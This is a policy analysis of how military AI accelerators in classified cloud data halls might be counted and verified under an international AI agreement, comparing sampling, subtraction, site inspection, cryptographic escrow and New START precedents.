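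### What would happen to the boundary

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) claims that the boundary between civilian computing and military command "has effectively vanished". That is a reasonable description of the power grid and the hardware supply chain, but it goes too far for classified cloud regions. How much the separation of those regions matters would depend partly on the choice between Carroll's approach and dedicated capacity.

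With dedicated capacity, most classified military work would stay inside enclaves, and the number of chips there would be a fairly stable upper limit on how many that work could use. That number could be many times larger than the number in use on a normal day. It would also exclude chips used for unclassified work in GovCloud and include chips that serve the intelligence agencies or contractors.

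Under Carroll's plan, fewer chips would be in enclaves, but a commercial chip could switch to military use within hours and return to civilian use the following week. Ten percent of the 2 million GPUs that Amazon plans to add in 2027 and 2028 would be 200,000, twice the number it has announced for classified work, and none of them would be in military use on an ordinary day.

The contracts could preserve some of the boundary between commercial and military computing. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet commit particular aircraft, and a computing reserve could likewise name particular data center halls or racks, so that the reserved chips would be listed before any emergency. If a company instead promised a quantity of computing from anywhere in its network, no particular chip would be military until a military job started on it.

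SCSP has promoted a version between the two, a Strategic Compute Reserve of commercial data centers that the government would secure and certify in peacetime and convert to classified work in wartime. At least the government and the companies would know in advance which buildings were included. Being on the list could put a data center at risk, because an enemy could more easily make the claim about it that Iran made about Amazon's site in Bahrain if its owner had signed a contract to serve the military in a war.

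## Whether military accelerators could be counted separately

A government that agreed to limit or declare its AI computing would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors into a Secret data hall. The other parties might still be able to work out how many accelerators it had there. A separate count is a figure for military accelerators that someone outside the owning government could check without merging it into the commercial total. The argument that such a count is possible has four premises:

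1. Outsiders know how many accelerators the world has produced.
2. Inspectors can verify the civilian ones.
3. The boundary between civilian and military chips is stable.
4. The state accepts disclosure of a military total.

If all four premises are true, the chips left after inspectors verify the civilian ones are the military's, and the state has no reason to obstruct the count. But the premises depend on each other, because anyone who knows the overall total and the civilian figure can calculate the military total. A state that wants to hide its military total therefore also has a reason to interfere with inspections of its civilian chips.

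### Knowing total production

The best support for the first premise is the narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and they think inspectors could follow new chips from those plants to the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten agree and would halt production at any plant inspectors could not track.

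Nobody has done this tracking for the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the chips that Epoch AI did not match to a named company, but that about a million, or 5% of the world total of 20.2 million, would still be unaccounted for. A production figure also leaves out what happened to the chips later. If operators scrapped 1% of the world's stock without reporting it, the total would still include about 200,000 chips that were no longer in data centers.

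In the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that old chips will continue to matter even as manufacturers make many new ones. In their view, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Tracking only new accelerators would work better for a military count. US classified regions hold perhaps 20,000 accelerators today, and Amazon plans to install 100,000 more for classified work. If tracking started before the new ones arrived, it would cover about five sixths of the combined stock.

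### Verifying the civilian chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a register in which data center operators list their chips and where they are. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample is there, so they would not have to look at every civilian chip.

Sampling suits this problem because a state that wants to understate its military stock has to overstate its civilian one. Suppose it hides 100,000 military chips by registering them in commercial halls. In a register of 20.2 million chips, about 0.5% of the entries would be false. If inspectors picked 600 entries at random and asked to see those chips, the chance of picking at least one false entry would be:

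1 − (1 − 0.005)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

One missing chip would prove little, though, because it could be under repair or in transit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests requiring data centers and storage sites to keep chips for a minimum period, so that an operator cannot always claim to have just shipped the chips inspectors ask to see.

Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. If 1% of entries contained them, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks to measure the error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, which is still about 50,000 of the 20.2 million chips. Inspectors would also need access in every country with a large number of civilian chips. Sampling the register cannot reveal unregistered chips.

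Servers around the world might eventually be able to verify a chip's location. In one proposal, they would send the chip a signal and estimate its distance from how long the reply took. Scher and Thiergart think secure versions are at least two years away, because a state could copy a chip's secret key and use it to reply from another machine. A chip in a Secret data hall could not reply, since its network has no connection to the internet. The method could therefore confirm where civilian chips are, but it could not show whether a chip that did not reply was military, broken or switched off.

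### Choosing a stable boundary

Inspectors would find a chip's presence in a classified enclave the easiest of the three definitions of a military chip to use, because it changes far less often than the chip's workload.

Counting only the chips in enclaves would leave out the Pentagon's unclassified computing, which accounts for about half of its JWCC orders by value. But unclassified work needs less protection, so an agreement could treat accelerators in GovCloud like any other commercial ones, and inspectors could count them without asking which customer was using them.

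The count would still not be purely military, because Secret and Top Secret halls also serve intelligence agencies, nuclear laboratories and defense contractors. A treaty could avoid the problem by counting "classified accelerators" instead.

Even this boundary changes as companies install new hardware. If Amazon adds its 100,000 GPUs evenly over 2027 and 2028, it will install about 4,200 a month, and a six-month-old figure could be 25,000 too low. Monthly notices of transfers would reduce that error, but they would not address a plan like Carroll's for using commercial chips in an emergency. A state with such a plan could truthfully declare its peacetime number and have several times as many chips in a war.

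### Subtraction

Analysts could estimate the military share by subtraction. They would count all the accelerators produced, subtract those that operators have scrapped and those that inspectors have verified as civilian, and treat the rest as military.

Suppose the world total of 20.2 million is wrong by 5%, the share that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain unaccounted for:

20,200,000 × 0.05 = 1,010,000 chips

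That is ten times a military stock of 100,000 and about 50 times the 20,000 that may be in US classified regions today. If the true number were 100,000, the estimate could fall anywhere between minus 910,000 and 1.1 million. Better inspections of civilian halls would not help, because the error is in the production total. To get within 10,000 chips of the true number, analysts would need a production total accurate to 0.05%.

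Subtraction works better for a single company. Amazon does not publish the size of its fleet, but it has announced plans to add about 3 million Nvidia GPUs, so 3 million can serve as an example fleet size.

| Starting total | Error of 5% | Error of 1% | Error of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 20.2 million chips | 1,010,000 | 202,000 | 20,200 |
| One company, 3 million chips | 150,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |

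A 5% error in one company's count is still larger than the 100,000 chips an analyst would be looking for. But a company knows its own fleet far better than outsiders know the world's, because it has to repair its machines and bill for them. If Amazon's inventory were accurate to 0.1%, the error would be 3,000 chips. That is accurate enough to count a stock of 100,000, but not one of 5,000, which is each vendor's share if the four JWCC companies divide today's 20,000 equally.

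A company-by-company calculation leaves out machines that the Pentagon owns. The residual from a worldwide calculation would include those machines, but it would also include smuggled chips, forgotten chips and every other country's military chips.

An error that is tolerable today may not be tolerable for long, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 1,100 in two years.

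### Counting at the site

Inspectors could instead start with a particular campus. The company would give them a plan of every building, with the classified hall marked as closed. The inspectors would count the accelerators in the commercial halls and check a sample of serial numbers. They would then work out the most accelerators the closed hall could hold from what they could measure outside it.

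Suppose the hall has 500 square metres of floor and a 4-megawatt power supply, and guards at the door have recorded 20 racks going in and none coming out. The table assumes that every rack holds 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, that each rack takes up 2.5 square metres including its share of the aisles, and that each GPU needs 2 kilowatts.

| Evidence | Calculation | Most GPUs the hall could hold or run |
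|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | 500 ÷ 2.5 = 200 racks, × 72 | 14,400 |
| Power supply | 4,000 kW ÷ 2 kW | 2,000 |
| Deliveries | 20 racks × 72 | 1,440 |

Inspectors would use the lowest figure, 1,440. The true number could be much lower because some of the racks might hold ordinary servers. The state could show this by opening a few racks before the inspectors went in.

A state could try to cheat on each of these measurements by building a hidden room, running a second power cable or bringing in chips in boxes labelled as spare parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a data center's design during construction to detect hidden rooms, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors do at nuclear plants. It also proposes that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

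To track boxes going in and out, Scher and Thiergart suggest that guards from both sides jointly monitor every entrance, as in the START nuclear treaty. In a Secret hall, though, the host would surely object to foreigners opening packages.

An inspection during construction could work for a new classified hall, which contains no secrets until the equipment arrives. Security officers might have to search the hall afterward for listening devices planted by a visitor. Existing halls are harder to inspect because nobody outside the government and the company recorded what went into them, so inspectors would have only the floor plan and the power supply to work from.

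The method also requires a complete list of sites, and satellites would probably miss today's small classified data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building, but a 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A classifier they cite found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. Although site inspections can limit what is in a declared hall, they therefore offer little protection against an undeclared one.

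### A declared total or ceiling

The simplest method is for the state to declare the number of military accelerators. The Pentagon could compile it from purchase and delivery records, including the cloud companies' own inventories. The monthly JWCC reports would help less because they count processor cores and may not separate GPUs from other chips.

Other countries would want a way to check the figure, and cryptography could provide part of it. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The Pentagon could list the serial number of every classified accelerator, add a secret random number to each entry so that nobody could guess the entry from its hash, and hand over only the hashes. It could later reveal single entries when asked, and any entry it had changed would no longer match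 its hash. Scher and Thiergart describe the general technique as cryptographic escrow.

Inspectors could then pick 6,000 GPUs at random from Nvidia's record of the 3 million it had shipped to Amazon. For each one, Amazon would have to show the chip in a commercial hall, prove that it had scrapped the chip, or ask the Pentagon to reveal the matching entry on the sealed list. If 100,000 of the 3 million were in classified halls, about 200 of the 6,000 should be on the list. Because of random variation, the resulting estimate of the classified total would have a margin of about 14,000 chips either way. Amazon would have to explain any chip it could not account for in one of these three ways.

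This is far more accurate than subtracting one estimate from another, and the Pentagon would reveal only about 200 serial numbers. It would not have to disclose where those chips were.

The shipping records are the weakness, because Nvidia and Amazon could leave 50,000 GPUs out of them at Washington's request. Baker and colleagues note a similar risk with a chip's stated speed, since a hardware vendor could collude with the state under inspection, especially if both are from the same country. TSMC's production records in Taiwan would offer a partial check on the shipping records.

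A state could instead declare a ceiling, such as "no more than 150,000 H100-equivalents in classified halls". It would reveal less and would not have to update the figure with every delivery, but if it had only 20,000, it could add 130,000 more without exceeding the ceiling.

Staff could also help expose a false declaration. Baker and colleagues propose interviews with them and protected channels for whistleblowers, with an agreed list of what they may disclose. Hundreds of technicians, guards and purchasing officers might know roughly how many racks a company had sent to a Secret hall. But many of them would have clearances and could face prosecution for telling a foreign inspector unless the government changed its secrecy rules.

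### How the main proposals treat military sites

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements would keep civilian AI away from military sites, monitor every large cluster, or check military computing indirectly. None appears to give specific rules for a classified hall that a cloud company runs.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to keep AI data centers separate from other computing and from sensitive military facilities. If inspectors estimate AI activity from a building's electricity use, a large non-AI workload in the same building would make the estimate unreliable. At a military facility, inspectors might see secrets unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart think states could separate the sites within one to two years.

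Current practice allows military and commercial facilities to share sites. The Pentagon is leasing land on its bases for private AI data centers, and its rules permit a Secret hall inside a commercial building. Scher and Thiergart don't discuss the second case in their two entries on separation, though it puts the sensitive facility inside the site that inspectors want to visit. Following their advice strictly would require companies to move such halls elsewhere. The remaining civilian sites would be easier to inspect, but outsiders would still not know how many chips had moved.

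The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put almost everything under monitoring. Any group of connected or neighbouring AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s could exist only in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a Blackwell Ultra has 288, so five of the newer chips would exceed that limit. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

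The draft's definition of a covered cluster has no exception for military or classified chips. If a treaty applied it literally, nobody would need a separate military count, because inspectors would be inside the Secret halls. Their presence would conflict with DISA's access rules, which require a clearance or an escort. The definition doesn't specify whether Amazon or the Pentagon would have to let the inspectors in.

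The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which shows why its supporters would not want to exempt military halls. At 40% of their advertised speed, 20,000 linked H100s would pass that limit in about 35 hours. Even the 830 or so GPUs at one average classified site would pass it in five weeks. Other countries could learn from a correct count that such a run was possible, but not whether anyone was doing one.

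Baker and colleagues address that question with compute accounting, which checks whether a state's declared activities add up to all the work its chips could have done. Inspectors can estimate the work from electricity:

operations = average power × time × operations per unit of energy

If 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts for a day at 40% of their advertised speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. The owner then has to show permitted jobs that add up to roughly that number. If the inspectors' estimate of the chips' efficiency could be off by 10%, the owner could hide the work of 1,000 chips. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring from outside the chips will have significant margins of error, and focus on activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

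Their framework would require organizations that own or use large amounts of AI computing to declare it. In a Secret region, Amazon is the owner and the Pentagon is a user, so both might have to report the same machines. The framework also treats scattered chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them. The classified chips would then be a small part of a fleet of millions if Amazon is that entity, or part of a separate military cluster spread across four companies if the Pentagon is. The framework doesn't specify which interpretation applies to a classified hall.

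Baker and colleagues consider how to decide whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. They suggest requiring providers to report what they detect. In a classified region, Amazon could report how many chips were running, but JWCC forbids it from monitoring the content of the Pentagon's work.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, go furthest in planning for secrecy. They assume militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that future treaties may have to cover it. One of their options would let a military prove it was following rules on the use of AI models without revealing anything else, including the location of its computers. They think states could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they built special monitoring hardware and a data center both sides trusted.

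The system could show that a known set of machines was following the rules. It would not produce a total by itself, because a state could submit one hall and leave out another. The paper also advises keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, which is close to Scher and Thiergart's advice and leaves the same question about mixed campuses unanswered.

### What disclosure would reveal

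Whether a state would accept disclosure depends on what it has to disclose, because revealing how many military accelerators it has, where they are, or how they are used carries very different risks.

A rival who learned that the United States had 20,000 H100s in classified data halls could estimate that they produce between 170 billion and 1.7 trillion tokens of text a day, assuming 100 to 1,000 tokens per second each. That range is too wide to help much with planning, and the chip count would not identify the models, agencies or missions involved. US secrecy rules allow but do not require officials to classify the count, so a president who wanted an agreement could release it.

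Repeated totals would reveal more than a single one. If the number tripled in six months, a rival would know that a buildup was under way. If it stayed flat during a war, the rival might guess that commanders were short of computing. A state could reduce both risks by publishing its chip total a year late. Harack and colleagues suggest a delay for checks on the use of AI models.

A list of locations would be more dangerous, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the risk but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They suggest that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the danger.

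Revealing the locations of data centers is riskier than revealing those of missile silos, which are built to survive an attack. A Secret hall may depend on the same transformers as a commercial campus, and Iran's attacks on Amazon in Bahrain show that such sites are already targets. A state might therefore give a list of locations to a few inspectors but refuse to publish it. The sealed list of serial numbers would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't show inspectors where to look.

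Usage records would reveal the most. The US military's AI use rose steeply during the war with Iran. If the rise began while staff were still planning the first strikes, a rival able to watch usage live could have had warning of them. Baker and colleagues also consider declarations of use more sensitive than declarations of ownership, because declarations of use would contain model weights and algorithms.

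*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspecting side record a hash and a time for all data entering or leaving a data center. The owner could later show that its declared jobs matched the hashes. An inspector could not read a prompt or a target list from the hashes, but the times might still show when the data center was busy. The Pentagon would also have to accept a monitoring device on the edge of a Secret network, and it would worry that the device had been built to spy on that network.

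A treaty that counted chips doing military work would need usage records, while one that counted chips in classified enclaves would not. This is another reason to define military chips by location. But many supporters of a treaty care mainly about what the chips do. A state could accept a total chip count and still refuse the checks that would show whether it was training a banned model.

### The New START comparison

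Governments have previously declared how many weapons they had without revealing the designs. The New START treaty, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Twice a year, the two countries exchanged figures for their forces, broken down by base, and each missile had its own identification number. In September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia declared 1,549.

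Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. On some of them, inspectors chose one missile and counted the objects on its front end. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could see how many there were but not what they looked like. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so inspectors didn't have to look inside.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) makes a similar comparison and calls a limited number of structured inspections that count specific hardware "a suggestive precedent" for data centers. For classified accelerators, the equivalent of the cover might be a closed rack that inspectors could count but not open. A counterpart to the bomber rule would count every rack of a certain size as 72 GPUs. This would overstate the number of accelerators in a state that filled such racks with ordinary servers, but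 the state would not have to open the racks.

The comparison with missiles under New START fails in several ways. Long-range missiles are large, belong to governments and have no civilian version, while an accelerator fits in a small box, may belong to Amazon and is identical to those that banks rent. An accelerator can also switch between military and commercial customers within a day, a problem New START's inspectors never faced with missiles.

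New START also limited deployed warheads but not those in storage. Moving many stored warheads onto missiles takes time and may attract attention, but a stored GPU could be running within weeks. A treaty that counted only installed chips would therefore miss much of the computing power a state could use.

The largest difference is in what other countries can still verify after cooperation ends. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States could still watch Russian silos, submarines and bomber bases by satellite. If a state declared 20,000 accelerators in data halls of 1 megawatt each and then refused further inspections, other countries would have no comparable way to check whether that number was still accurate.
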